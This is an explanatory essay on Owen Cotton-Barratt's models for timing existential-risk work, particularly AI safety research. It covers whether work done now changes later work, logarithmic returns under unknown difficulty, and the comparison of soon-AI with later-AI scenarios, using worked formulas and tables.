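# Does work on a problem today change how much work is done on it later, and what follows for when to work on a risk?

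## What does it mean to assume that work today leaves later work unchanged?

People trying to reduce existential risks, meaning threats that could kill everyone or permanently wreck humanity's prospects, have to decide when to work as well as what to work on. Models for this decision often rely on the fixed-later-work assumption, which is that work done now has no effect on the total amount of other work done on the problem. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) stated this assumption, called it questionable, and showed that the opposite assumption reverses his model's ranking.

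Suppose a foundation can pay for ten researcher-years of work on a dangerous technology, either now or in twenty years. To compare the two options, it has to know what ten researcher-years would achieve, which depends on how much work other people do. If others will put in 90 researcher-years before the danger arrives, the foundation supplies a tenth of all the work on the problem. If they will put in 9,990, it supplies a thousandth, and others would probably have found most of what its researchers find.

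The foundation must also ask whether its own choice will change those numbers. Money spent now might draw in students who are still working on the problem in twenty years, or it might lead another funder to think the problem is already taken care of. Money spent just before the danger arrives leaves little time for either effect. The assumption that later work is fixed excludes both. In the simplest model, ignoring interest on the money, paying now then differs from paying later in two ways. The danger may come before the twenty years are up, which would make the later money useless, and researchers in twenty years will probably know better what to work on.

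The discussion goes back to July 2014, when the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that the same hour of work can be worth very different amounts at different dates. He thought that research on a specific risk gains from waiting, while recruiting, training and finding the right direction gain from an early start. Ord didn't use quantitative models, but suggested that they might add a good deal. Cotton-Barratt's report provided some, and also gave a reason to do research early. Nobody knows when a risk will arrive, and if it arrives soon, only people working today can do anything about it.

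### What the assumption covers

Under this assumption, in the report's wording, our work has "no effect on the total (relevance-adjusted) amount of other work" on the problem. "Relevance-adjusted" means a year of badly aimed work counts as less than a year.

Later work can still grow under this assumption. Other people's spending may double each decade, as long as it would have doubled anyway. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, called the assumption unresponsive funding and let spending on the problem rise at a constant rate every year. A funder can also assume that its own choice won't change the amount of later work while being very unsure what that amount will be. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the stronger assumption that we know the rest of the world's effort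 in advance, though it acknowledges in an appendix that we might not.

The 2014 article also shows how much an estimate can depend on this assumption. It considers problems whose solution brings benefits every year afterwards, so an extra dollar helps mainly by bringing the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt reasons that a dollar added today brings it forward by 1/R of a year, where R is the world's annual spending in dollars when the solution arrives. For nuclear fusion, he guessed at spending of $5 billion a year, benefits of $1,000 billion a year, and an even chance of success by the time the world has spent a hundred times as much as it has today. That gave about $22 of benefit per dollar. But this estimate holds only if the extra dollar doesn't change what others spend. If it led another funder to withdraw a dollar immediately, the solution would come no sooner, and if it drew in a second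 dollar, the gain would roughly double.

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt wrote that he doubts the assumption that work today leaves later work unchanged, but still finds the model based on it informative. The model isolates what he calls the direct value of work, which is what the work itself does towards solving the problem, apart from any influence on other people. It also lets a modeller estimate the total of other work once and use that figure for every option. Finally, it gives one end of a range. His second model assumes the opposite extreme, that extra work today raises all later work in proportion, and he expects the truth to lie between the two.

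In the 2014 article he defended the assumption more optimistically. He granted that it could fail in either direction, because work in an area can attract others by showing that the area is worthwhile, but may also displace other funding by using up the best opportunities. He expected no response in the very short term, possibly some attraction in the medium term, and perhaps displacement in the long term. On balance he believed the assumption was "approximately correct", but he had no data for this and asked for some. Attraction and displacement may not cancel, and even if the amounts did, the timing might still matter, since earlier funding is generally worth more. The 2015 defence is better because it does not need the assumption to be nearly true.

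### Amount, productivity and the easy parts

Taken as a claim about amounts, the fixed-later-work assumption means only that work done now doesn't change how much work is done later. It would be false if, for example, a researcher published a good paper on a neglected risk and two students read it and joined the field. But the assumption allows the paper to change how much each year of later work achieves. The paper may contain a method that lets everyone in the field get more done in a year. It may also settle an easy question, so that whoever comes next faces a harder one and each further year of work brings less.

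Ord's essay already distinguishes the amount of labour from its productivity. He discusses labour that produces more labour under the heading of growth. He treats training, better organisation and changes of course separately because they make later labour more effective without necessarily adding to it.

Economists who study research draw a similar line. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of fitting an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

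(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here A is the level of a technology, I is the research effort going into it at a given moment, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort at one moment adds to progress, since researchers working at the same time may get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how much harder each further percentage improvement becomes as the technology advances. The amount of later work is the future path of I. Better tools and the using up of easy questions both act through A, and β measures only their net effect. We can therefore hold the whole future path of I fixed while still letting today's discoveries make tomorrow's easier or harder to find.

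The 2015 report separates the amount of later work from its productivity less clearly. Cotton-Barratt adjusts other people's work for relevance before counting it, so advice that steered later researchers towards better targets would raise the adjusted total even if nobody worked an extra hour. Read strictly, the assumption rules out that effect too. It seems clearer to apply the assumption only to the amount of work, and to note that his first model has no separate term for productivity. The model does include the exhaustion of the easy parts of the problem, and its results depend on this.

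### Marginal value, deadlines, relevance and total work

The marginal value of work is the expected benefit of one extra unit of it, given all the other work that people will do. It can differ enormously from the average value. A field may have done a lot of good while one more year of work in it does almost none, because other people have already done that work or soon will. Cotton-Barratt argues in an article on research fields that the average would be the right measure only if research that we skip now could never be done, whereas in practice somebody will probably do it later. Returns diminish when the marginal value falls as the total amount of work rises.

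A deadline is the date by which people must have solved a problem for the solution to help. For most large risks, this date is uncertain. Cotton-Barratt takes the example of roughly human-level artificial intelligence and considers two scenarios, one in which it arrives within 20 years of his writing (S, for soon) and one in which it arrives after 20 to 70 years (L, for later). He admits that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but he put it where he thought the best strategies would diverge. He leaves out longer arrival times because he thinks current work probably matters less in those cases. Asteroid risk, by contrast, is spread roughly evenly over time, as EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* points out, while climate change is likely to do moderate harm in the near term and potentially much more in the long term.

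Relevance, written n, is how useful a unit of work done now is compared with a unit done close to the deadline. It is normally below 1 because we know less about what will be useful against more distant risks, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may later learn that another part of the problem was the critical one, or that policy mattered more than research. Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, which would suggest an n below 0.1. That is probably too low as an estimate of n alone, because his reasons for the figure include the chance that others would have done the work anyway, which belongs under total work in Cotton-Barratt's model.

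Total work, written r, is all the relevance-weighted work, past and future, that people do on a problem before its deadline. Work to date, written h, is the part already done. People who call a problem neglected are usually thinking of the present, but a problem can have a tiny h and a very large r. *Neglectedness should account for AI labour*, a short forum comment, similarly argues that people choosing causes should count future labour, including that of AI systems, if it comes before the deadline. An early deadline reduces r, so with diminishing returns each unit of work is worth more if the deadline is early than if it is late.

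### Logarithmic returns from not knowing the difficulty

How much more depends on how fast returns diminish. Both models in the 2015 report use logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of total work adds the same amount to the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt had derived logarithmic returns in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), assuming little more than that we don't know how hard the problem is.

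He assumes that a problem of difficulty D takes D units of work to solve, and that any less work achieves nothing. He is considering one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling the Goldbach conjecture, where we don't know how much work we need even to the nearest power of ten. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but we could estimate the cost. His rough test for this kind of ignorance is that the probability of D falling in any tenfold range, from X to 10X, should be no more than 30%.

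Now let the difficulty be equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between a lower bound a and an upper bound b. On a logarithmic scale the probability is then flat, like a box. The box is ln(b/a) wide, and x units of work cover a stretch of ln(x/a), so the chance of success with x units is the fraction covered:

P(x) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

Doubling x adds ln 2 to the numerator wherever one starts, and so adds the same amount to P. The derivative of P with respect to x gives the chance that one more unit makes the difference:

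P′(x) = 1 / (x · ln(b/a))

For example, if a = 1 and b = 1,000,000, the box spans six orders of magnitude, ln(b/a) is about 13.8, and each doubling adds 0.693/13.8, or about 5 percentage points.

| Total work (units) | Chance of success | Chance after doubling the total | Chance that one more unit makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3% | 38.4% | about 1 in 1,400 |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 55.0% | about 1 in 14,000 |
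| 10,000 | 66.7% | 71.7% | about 1 in 140,000 |
| 100,000 | 83.3% | 88.4% | about 1 in 1.4 million |

The bounds are guesses, but the result depends on them less than one might expect. If b had been 1,000, the box would have spanned three orders of magnitude instead of six, and an extra unit would have been worth twice as much at any total inside both boxes. Each order of magnitude would also have held a third of the probability, narrowly failing the 30% test. Cotton-Barratt uses the same comparison to explain why he drops this factor from the simple version of his 2015 model, which leaves the marginal chance of success proportional to n/r.

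The formula uses r because it assumes that work today leaves later work unchanged. Suppose that people have done 100 units of work so far and will do 900 more before the deadline. An extra unit today raises the final total from 1,000 to 1,001, so it counts at the rate for 1,000, which is a tenth of the rate for 100. This is true even if the extra unit goes to an easy question, because other people would have answered that question before the deadline and can now move on to the next one. If the extra unit led others to do more or fewer than 900 units, the answer would change.

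When r is uncertain, the 2015 report recommends averaging 1/r rather than taking the inverse of the average r. If r is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000, its average is 5,050, and the inverse of that is about 0.0002. The average of 1/r is about 0.005, some 25 times as large, because nearly all the expected value of an extra unit comes from the case where few other people work on the problem.

The derivation so far describes beliefs before anyone has started work. If people have put in h units without success, the difficulty must exceed h, so we cut off the part of the box below h and rescale the rest. With h = 1,000 in the example, three orders of magnitude remain, and each further doubling adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 5. The marginal chance still falls as 1/x. This update assumes that a solution exists and that failure is evidence only about difficulty.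 A reply in the comments on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* allows for insoluble problems by multiplying the value of the work by the probability that the problem is soluble. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models an agent who has to brainstorm approaches, and for whom a lack of success is ambiguous evidence.

Cotton-Barratt treats flat beliefs as an approximation. In his example, the flat box stays within a factor of about two of a smoother curve over the central range. He also names cases where the approximation fails badly. If a task includes a routine part that will certainly take 1,000 units of work, the first 999 are worthless alone. If a slow but certain method would take 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps when total work reaches 100,000.

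He also compares the box with a Pareto distribution, a thick-tailed curve that results from assuming no scale for the difficulty. Under this distribution, after h units without success, the next unit has a chance α/h of succeeding, where α sets how thick the tail is. He takes this as broad agreement with the box, but the agreement covers only the next unit. For an extra unit on top of a larger eventual total r, the Pareto distribution gives α · h^α / r^(α+1), which falls faster than 1/r. With α = 1, doubling the eventual total cuts the value of an extra unit to a quarter, compared with a half under the box.

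Some evidence for logarithmic returns comes from whole fields of research. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources behind them grow exponentially, the pattern that logarithmic returns produce. Cotton-Barratt adds that approvals of new drugs in the United States have followed a roughly straight line despite exponentially growing spending, though he allows that running out of easy targets may not be the only cause. These are counts of many discoveries across a field, and a single problem with a deadline could behave differently. The same article cites work that found returns diminish more slowly in young fields, closer to a square root, and a neglected risk is likely to be a young field. Cotton-Barratt ends the 2015 report by warning that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change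 its conclusions.

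## What follows if later work really is fixed?

In Cotton-Barratt's first model, other people do the same amount of work on AI risk whatever we do. He compares one extra unit of work aimed at early AI (S) with one aimed at later AI (L), counting only each unit's direct contribution to a solution. The two may be quite different kinds of work. If AI comes soon, he suggests, researchers might look for ways to give an AI system the right values, and make assumptions about what the system will look like in order to solve at least some cases. If it comes later, it could make more sense to encourage people to start careers in AI safety, which may take decades to produce results.

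The value of a unit of work on scenario X is the probability that we face X, multiplied by the probability that one more unit of work solves it:

v(X) = p(X) × m(X)

With logarithmic returns, m(X) rises with the relevance of present work and falls as total work grows, so it is proportional to n(X)/r(X). Dividing the value for S by the value for L gives:

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

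If the result is above 1, the extra unit does more direct good when aimed at S.

### Likelihood, relevance and total work

The likelihood ratio, p(S)/p(L), compares the absolute probabilities of facing each scenario. If a war destroys civilisation before anyone has built advanced AI, that future counts towards neither S nor L. Distant scenarios are therefore somewhat less likely, because a war or other catastrophe could happen first.

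The relevance ratio, n(S)/n(L), should normally be above 1, because we can probably foresee a system ten years away more clearly than one fifty years away.

The total-work ratio has L in the numerator because our work is worth less when other people do more. The ratio can easily be large. Suppose AI arrives after 10 years in S and after 45 years in L, the midpoints of the two periods. If people do the same amount of work every year, L receives 4.5 times as much as S. If annual work grows by 4% a year, L receives about 10 times as much, and with 10% growth about 45 times. These figures ignore past work and differences in relevance, and they assume the growth would have happened anyway.

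The advice to average 1/r matters here too. Suppose S will certainly receive 100 units of work, while L is equally likely to receive 100 or 10,000. The ratio r(L)/r(S) is then either 1 or 100, which averages about 50, but averaging 1/r within each scenario and then taking the ratio of those averages gives about 2. In a footnote to his appendix, Cotton-Barratt states the general rule that we should compare the expected values of the two kinds of work, not take the expected value of their ratio. Total work is presumably harder to predict in L than in S, because L is further away. If so, people who name a typical ratio will tend to make S look better than it is.

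### What the estimates give

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of each ratio from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, p(S)/p(L) | eight, after a discussion, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance, n(S)/n(L) | five, without discussion: 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work, r(L)/r(S) | five, without discussion: 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |

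Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. By this estimate, the direct effect of extra work on S is "around three times more valuable" than that of extra work on L, even though S is less than a quarter as likely as L by the median estimate.

This evidence is weak. The estimators all worked at one institute, and the eight who estimated the likelihood ratio had discussed it first. Cotton-Barratt also lists the estimates without linking them to people, so readers can't tell whether each person's figures favour soon-focused or later-focused work. He warns that replacing one person's estimates with another's might turn a definite preference for soon-focused work into one for later-focused work.

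With the other two ratios at their medians, work on S is more valuable as long as L receives more than about three times as much total work as S. Four of the five estimates are above that, but the lowest, 1.4, gives a result of 0.46, which makes work on L about twice as valuable. No other single estimate reverses the ranking when it replaces its median, though the lowest relevance estimate brings the result down to 1.1. Taking the lowest estimate of every ratio makes work on L about eight times as valuable, and taking the highest makes work on S about 150 times as valuable, but probably nobody held either combination.

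So the answer depends heavily on how much work people would do before an early deadline. Someone who expects a rush of researchers and money once AI is visibly close could reasonably put the total-work ratio as low as 1.4. The rush would happen in both S and L, and most of the relevant work might be done during it.

Cotton-Barratt expects the psychology of researchers to lead to too little work on S. Suppose it is reasonable today to give AI a 1% chance of coming soon. In most of the other 99% of cases, people will look back and think the chance was practically zero, and it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste of time. He admits that people also prefer close, concrete problems, which could lead to too much work on S, but he thinks this effect is weaker. He offers no data for either effect.

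He hesitates to take the models' output at face value, but he thinks they give good reason to believe that work on neither scenario is several orders of magnitude more valuable than work on the other. If so, an unusually good opportunity in one will often be better than a typical opportunity in the other. He also sees weak support for putting more work into S, which seems about as strong a conclusion as such rough estimates can support.

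The figure of 3.3 also leaves out some of the value of work on L. Cotton-Barratt thinks this work is useful mainly because it attracts attention and more work, a benefit that the fixed-later-work assumption excludes. When he includes it in his second model, the ranking reverses.

The model also assumes that averting a catastrophe is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, instead estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because a fast transition carries more risk of extreme concentration of power. These dates don't match S and L, but a correction of that size would reduce 3.3 to between 2.2 and 2.5, so it matters much less than the disagreement about total work.

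### Why work that helps in both scenarios is worth more now

Some work will help whenever AI arrives, so the question is when to do it. The foundation, for example, could pay for ten researcher-years now or in twenty years. Work done now can help in both S and L, but work done after the soon period can help only in L.

Suppose there is an 18% chance of S and an 82% chance of L. This matches the median likelihood ratio of 0.22 if we ignore every other possibility. Let total work be 100 units in S and 1,000 in L, and suppose that work is equally relevant whenever people do it. These figures are an illustration. Leaving out the constant that applies to every case, the values are:

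| | If AI comes soon | If AI comes later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit done now | 0.18/100 = 0.00180 | 0.82/1,000 = 0.00082 | 0.00262 |
| One unit done after the soon period | 0 | 0.82/1,000 = 0.00082 | 0.00082 |

The unit of work done now is worth about 3.2 times as much. Nearly 70% of its value comes from S, although S has a probability of only 18%.

The risk of missing the deadline explains only a small part of this advantage. If total work were 1,000 units in both scenarios, working now would be about 1.2 times as valuable as waiting. The rest arises because few other people will have worked on the problem if the deadline is early.

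Ord separates these two effects in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay. He estimates that a new book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving before then. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, a fairly small loss. But he adds that AI safety and governance will probably be less neglected later, which makes direct work on them more valuable now. He says this sometimes matters more than the risk of being too late.

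The same reasoning works when the deadline could fall in any year. A unit of work done at date t can help with every deadline T that comes after t, and with none that comes before. Its value is the sum, over all those later deadlines, of

p(T) × n(t, T) / r(T)

where n(t, T) is the relevance of work done at date t to a deadline at date T. If relevance is always 1, waiting can only remove terms from the sum, so earlier work is never worth less. In practice n(t, T) rises as t approaches T, and this can make waiting worthwhile.

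### Nearsightedness as a reason to wait

The example gave present work full relevance, which is hard to square with the "less than a tenth" in Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. To see what low relevance would do, keep the probabilities and totals from the example, but let present work have a relevance of 0.15 in S and 0.1 in L. This preserves the median relevance ratio of 1.5. One unit done now is then worth

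0.18 × 0.15/100 + 0.82 × 0.1/1,000 = 0.00035

while a unit done close to the later deadline, with a relevance of 1, is still worth 0.00082. Waiting now wins by about 2.3 times.

The two would be equal if present work had a relevance of about 0.35 in S and 0.23 in L. Nobody has measured relevance, and values above or below these seem defensible, since Ord's figure doesn't describe relevance alone. He mentions both the danger of aiming at the wrong thing and the possibility that later tools might make the research much easier.

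The calculation also overstates the value of waiting, because it gives the later unit full relevance. Under L the deadline could fall anywhere in a fifty-year period, so someone who starts work just after the soon period may still be decades early. If their work has a relevance of 0.4, it is worth 0.00033, slightly less than the unit done now. To get the full benefit of waiting, they would have to recognise that the deadline was close while they still had time to act.

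Ord gives another reason to start some research early, which he calls serial depth. Research on a risk may need a long series of steps, each of which has to be finished before the next can start, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Many people working at once just before the deadline would then achieve less than the same number of researcher-years spread over a longer period. This reason for starting early would apply even if the total amount of work were fixed. But Ord is less sure of this factor than of any other in the essay, and notes that the business examples suggest a lead time of a couple of years at most. A lead time that short would be a reason not to leave everything to the last year, but it hardly affects the choice between working now and working in twenty years.

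Nearsightedness mainly affects research on specific risks. It affects money, political influence and committed supporters much less, because people can direct them to whatever turns out to matter. However, these resources reduce the risk largely by increasing the amount of work done later, an effect the first model cannot include.

### Does taking the easy parts first cancel out?

Before the 2015 report, a commenter on Ord's essay made a version of its argument for early work. If the amount of AI safety work is growing, the commenter wrote, people who work sooner do a larger fraction of the total. For example, AI risks might arrive in 10 or 50 years, with much of the safety research happening after year 20. Someone working today would make a larger relative contribution if AI arrived in 10 years than if it arrived in 50.

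An anonymous reply objected that people who take the easy parts first leave only harder parts to others, which makes the others' work less effective, and that the two effects "should cancel out".

For a single known deadline, this is right. Take the box from the previous section, which runs from 1 to 1,000,000 units, and suppose again that other people have done 100 units of work and will do 900 more before the deadline. We can add 100 units, either before their 900 or after. The gains in the chance of success, in percentage points, are:

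| | From our 100 units | From the others' 900 units | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| We work first | 5.02 | 12.34 | 17.36 |
| We work last | 0.69 | 16.67 | 17.36 |

If we go first, our work appears to achieve about seven times as much. But other people then achieve 4.33 points less, because we have already answered the easier questions. We add 0.69 points to the final chance of success whether we go first or later.

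Cotton-Barratt used similar reasoning in his 2014 article on cost-effectiveness. He compared a sole funder who pays for extra research today with one who waits a year to spend the same money. By the end of the second year both have paid for the same amount of research, so he left later years out of the comparison. Spending early gives a chance of having the solution a year sooner, while waiting earns interest. For a risk with a known date, having the solution a year sooner has no value in itself, as long as it arrives in time, so interest and better information would both favour waiting.

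The objection fails when the deadline is uncertain, because the effects cancel only if the other people get to do their 900 units. Suppose the deadline might fall when they have done only 100. Our early work then raises the total from 100 to 200 and adds 5.02 points to the chance of success, whereas waiting would have added nothing. It doesn't make anyone's later work less effective, because no later work gets done before the deadline.

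With the same 18% and 82% probabilities, our 100 units add about 1.47 points on average if we do them now and 0.57 if we wait, a ratio of 2.6. This is lower than the 3.2 for a single unit because 100 units is a large addition to a total of 100, and the last units achieve less than the first.

In a follow-up comment, what appears to be the same person comes close to conceding this. The commenter agrees that if AI could arrive in 10 years and the safety work would otherwise happen only in 20, that would be a reason to do the work sooner. The commenter still maintains that work done decades before a risk appears is less valuable, but that is a point about nearsightedness and doesn't depend on the easy parts cancelling out.

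If work is equally relevant at both dates, doing it early makes no difference in L and helps in S, as long as an extra unit has any chance of helping in S. The reply to the objection therefore doesn't depend on logarithmic returns. How quickly returns diminish affects only the size of the advantage.

That proviso could fail. Cotton-Barratt notes that even if we have no idea how hard fusion is, we can be practically certain that spending another $100 on it today won't solve it today, because we know a solution isn't imminent. We might know something similar about an early deadline. If making AI safe includes a routine part that will certainly take 1,000 units of work, and people can do only 100 units before AI arrives, then an extra unit achieves nothing in S. The possibility of an early deadline then gives us no reason to start now, and nearsightedness is a reason to wait.

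## What follows if work today raises later work in proportion?

In Cotton-Barratt's second model, work already done on a problem brings in further work. If we raise the total work done so far on early AI (S) by 1%, that total stays 1% higher at every later date than it would otherwise have been. The same is true of later AI (L). This reverses the first model's ranking and puts work on L ahead of work on S.

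### Why the deadline drops out

Let h be the work to date on a problem, and let total work grow at a constant rate f. If the deadline is T years away, total work by then is

r = h · e^(fT)

Now add one unit today. Work to date rises from h to h + 1, and everything that grows out of it rises in the same proportion, so the total at the deadline becomes

(h + 1) · e^(fT) = r · (1 + 1/h)

By the deadline, the one unit has turned into r/h units. With logarithmic returns, the gain in the chance of success is proportional to

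ln(r · (1 + 1/h)) − ln(r) = ln(1 + 1/h)

This is very close to 1/h when h is much larger than one unit. It doesn't depend on T or f. A later deadline gives the extra unit more time to multiply, but it also makes the total larger, so each further unit adds less value. With logarithmic returns, these effects cancel exactly.

For example, suppose people have done 100 units of work so far and the total doubles every ten years. Using the earlier box of possible difficulties, from 1 to 1,000,000 units, the gains in the chance of success are:

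| Deadline | Total without the extra unit | Total with it | Gain, in percentage points | Gain if later work were fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in 10 years | 200 | 202 | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| in 30 years | 800 | 808 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| in 50 years | 3,200 | 3,232 | 0.072 | 0.002 |

The value of an extra unit on problem X is therefore proportional to p(X)/h(X), and comparing the two problems gives

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)]

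Relevance has dropped out too. This is reasonable if past work was about as relevant as today's, because an extra unit is then 1/h of the existing stock, even if neither is very relevant. If today's work is much more relevant, we should count past work for less, which makes h smaller.

### What the estimates give

Five estimates of h(L)/h(S) from the Future of Humanity Institute were 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5 and 10. The median estimate is that L had received three times as much work as S by 2015. Multiplying this by the median likelihood ratio gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on L is "perhaps half again as valuable" as work on S, counting only growth effects.

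S is still more neglected than L, but this favours S less than it did in the first model. The median ratios for relevance and total work together multiplied the likelihood ratio by 15 in that model, but the multiplier here is only 3. Since S is 0.22 times as likely as L, it needs a multiplier of about 4.5 to rank above L.

Two of the five estimates of the h ratio are above 4.5. A ratio of 6.5 makes work on S about 1.4 times as valuable as work on L, and a ratio of 10 makes it 2.2 times as valuable. The case for L is therefore less robust in the second model than in the first, where only one of the five estimates of total work reversed the ranking.

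People can disagree about the amount of work to date, even though it lies in the past and somebody could in principle count it, because they first have to decide which past work was aimed at which scenario. The tenfold spread among colleagues at one institute suggests that they made this decision differently.

### An argument for starting early

The second model favours working now, even though it also favours the later scenario. A unit of work is worth 1/h at the time it is done, and h grows over time. If h doubles every ten years, a unit done today is worth twice as much as one done in ten years and four times as much as one done in twenty. Unlike in the first model, this would be true even if we knew the deadline was fifty years away.

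Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, already knew a similar argument, which Matt Wage called the haste consideration. He thought that most people, if they were strategic, could recruit someone at least as effective as themselves in less than two years. If every recruit does the same, someone who starts two years earlier ends up with twice as many altruists.

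In *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, Tomasik tests this reasoning on the past. He imagines an activist movement in the 1970s growing by 50% a year. If that growth compounded indefinitely, one person's year of work in 1975 would be worth 58 person-years in 1985 and more than 190,000 in 2005. He allows that something like this might be true of a founder such as Peter Singer, who helped start the modern animal-rights movement, but he presumes that even this movement would have emerged without Singer, perhaps a little smaller or a few years later. This makes it hard to believe that full feedback is normal over several decades, though it doesn't refute the second model, which needs to hold only until the deadline.

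### What the model takes for granted

Cotton-Barratt thinks the model rests on unrealistic assumptions. One is that attention to a problem grows mostly because of the attention and work it has already received. If researchers instead join AI safety because they read about new AI systems in the news, they would have come without our extra unit of work. That unit then adds only itself to the total, however much the total grows.

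He also assumes that work on each problem keeps growing exponentially until people need the solution. He thinks both assumptions push the answer towards L, presumably because a boost to L has decades longer to compound. So by his own account, 0.66 is probably too low.

The evidence on growth is mixed. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 600 full-time equivalent staff at technical AI safety organisations. Exponential growth of 21% a year fits the technical staff numbers best, but a straight line fits those for policy, governance and advocacy well. The count applies each organisation's present staff to every year since its founding, which overstates the early numbers and so probably understates the growth. Even with accurate numbers, the curve would look the same whether researchers attracted one another or AI progress attracted them all.

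The third assumption is that work on S doesn't affect how much work is done on L, or the reverse. Cotton-Barratt also considers this unrealistic, but isn't sure which way it biases the answer. Forethought gives a reason to think it undervalues work on S, namely that research aimed at short timelines builds a community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. If newcomers chose their problem regardless of what had first attracted them, a unit of work on S would bring in the same later work as a unit on L. The two units would then differ only in their direct value, which is higher for S on the median estimates.

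The spillover could also be harmful. A large body of work on S could give the impression that researchers are confident AI is coming soon. If it doesn't arrive, they may look silly, and people may be less willing to listen to warnings about later AI. Cotton-Barratt raises this worry himself, though he thinks researchers should be able to guard against it.

The full model, in his appendix, has two more ratios, which he leaves out of the simple version because he expects both to be fairly close to 1. One compares how widely our beliefs about each problem's difficulty are spread, as in the first model. The other compares the growth rates of the two fields, which could differ if one problem is easier to build support for.

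The growth-rate ratio seems unnecessary if h is all historical work, as Cotton-Barratt defines it, because the growth rate cancels out in the derivation. A 1% boost today is still a 1% boost at the deadline, whether the field grows at 5% or 20% a year. The ratio would make sense if h were the work done each year. When spending grows exponentially, as Cotton-Barratt noted in 2014, the total to date is roughly the yearly amount divided by the growth rate. So for a given yearly amount, a faster-growing field has a smaller stock of past work, and an extra unit raises that stock by a larger percentage.

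### How much feedback reverses the ranking?

Both models are special cases of a single formula. A unit of work done now adds n to the relevance-weighted total directly, and adds a further g through the later work it induces. With logarithmic returns, each of these additions is worth 1/r, so

m(X) is proportional to (n + g)/r

In the first model, g is zero, so (n + g)/r is n/r. In the second, the total rises by r/h, so n + g = r/h and (n + g)/r is 1/h.

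We can now ask what happens in between. Let φ be the share of full feedback that actually occurs, so that φ = 0 gives the first model and φ = 1 gives the second. The value of an extra unit on problem X is then proportional to

p(X) × [(1 − φ) · n/r + φ/h]

In this example, all work is in multiples of the work already done on S, so h(S) = 1 and h(L) = 3. Relevance is 0.75 for S and 0.5 for L, and total work is 5 for S and 50 for L. The ratios between L and S match the median ratios from the 2015 estimates, but the levels are invented for illustration. The second column of results multiplies both totals by four, so the ratio between them stays at 10.

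| Share of full feedback (φ) | v(S)/v(L) with r(S) = 5, r(L) = 50 | v(S)/v(L) with r(S) = 20, r(L) = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The ranking flips at a φ of about 17% with the smaller totals and about 5% with the larger ones. The first model gives 3.3 in both cases, so someone who estimates only the ratio r(L)/r(S) would miss this difference. Once there is any feedback, the result also depends on how much larger the final totals are than the work done so far.

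A small share of full feedback is enough because most of the work on L lies ahead. With the smaller totals, people have done only 3 of the 50 units that L will eventually receive. Full feedback would turn one extra unit on L into 50/3, or about 17 units, while the direct contribution of that unit is only half a unit. Even 17% of full feedback induces about 2.7 units of later work, more than five times the direct contribution. With the larger totals, full feedback would turn the extra unit into about 67 units, and 5% of full feedback would still induce more than 3 units of later work.

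For work on L to overtake work on S, a unit of work done today has to cause roughly three more units before a later deadline, whether the share is 5% or 17%. This is a more demanding requirement than those percentages suggest. A year of research that is published but never followed up falls far short of it, while a year that persuades one good student to spend a career on the problem far exceeds it, if the student wouldn't otherwise have done so. The ranking therefore depends on how often work leads to that much further work.

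The formula also gives both problems the same φ. That would be wrong if feedback weakened over time, because it would have longer to weaken for L.

### What a plateau does

If the number of people working on a problem each year eventually levels off, an early boost only brings the field's growth forward by a few weeks or months. Once the field reaches its full size, it is no larger than it would have been without the boost.

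Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, works this out for social movements that have a natural eventual size. The extra work that results from a boost is

(eventual size − current size) × the time by which growth is brought forward

He imagines a movement of 10,000 people that gains 10 members a day and will eventually have 100,000. Ten additional members bring its growth forward by one day, which adds a day's work by 90,000 people, or about 250 years of one person's work. Each additional member therefore adds about 25 years of work. If the movement will only ever reach 20,000 people, each adds 2.5 years, and if it will reach 10 million, each adds about 2,500 years.

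These are values for one more member, who stays and recruits others, so they can't be used to estimate how much later work one more year of research induces. He also thinks that counting new members probably overstates the effect, because a recruit brings the growth path forward only if outsiders' awareness of the movement advances at the same rate. And if a problem has a deadline that comes before the movement reaches its eventual size, the formula has to use the size at the deadline instead.

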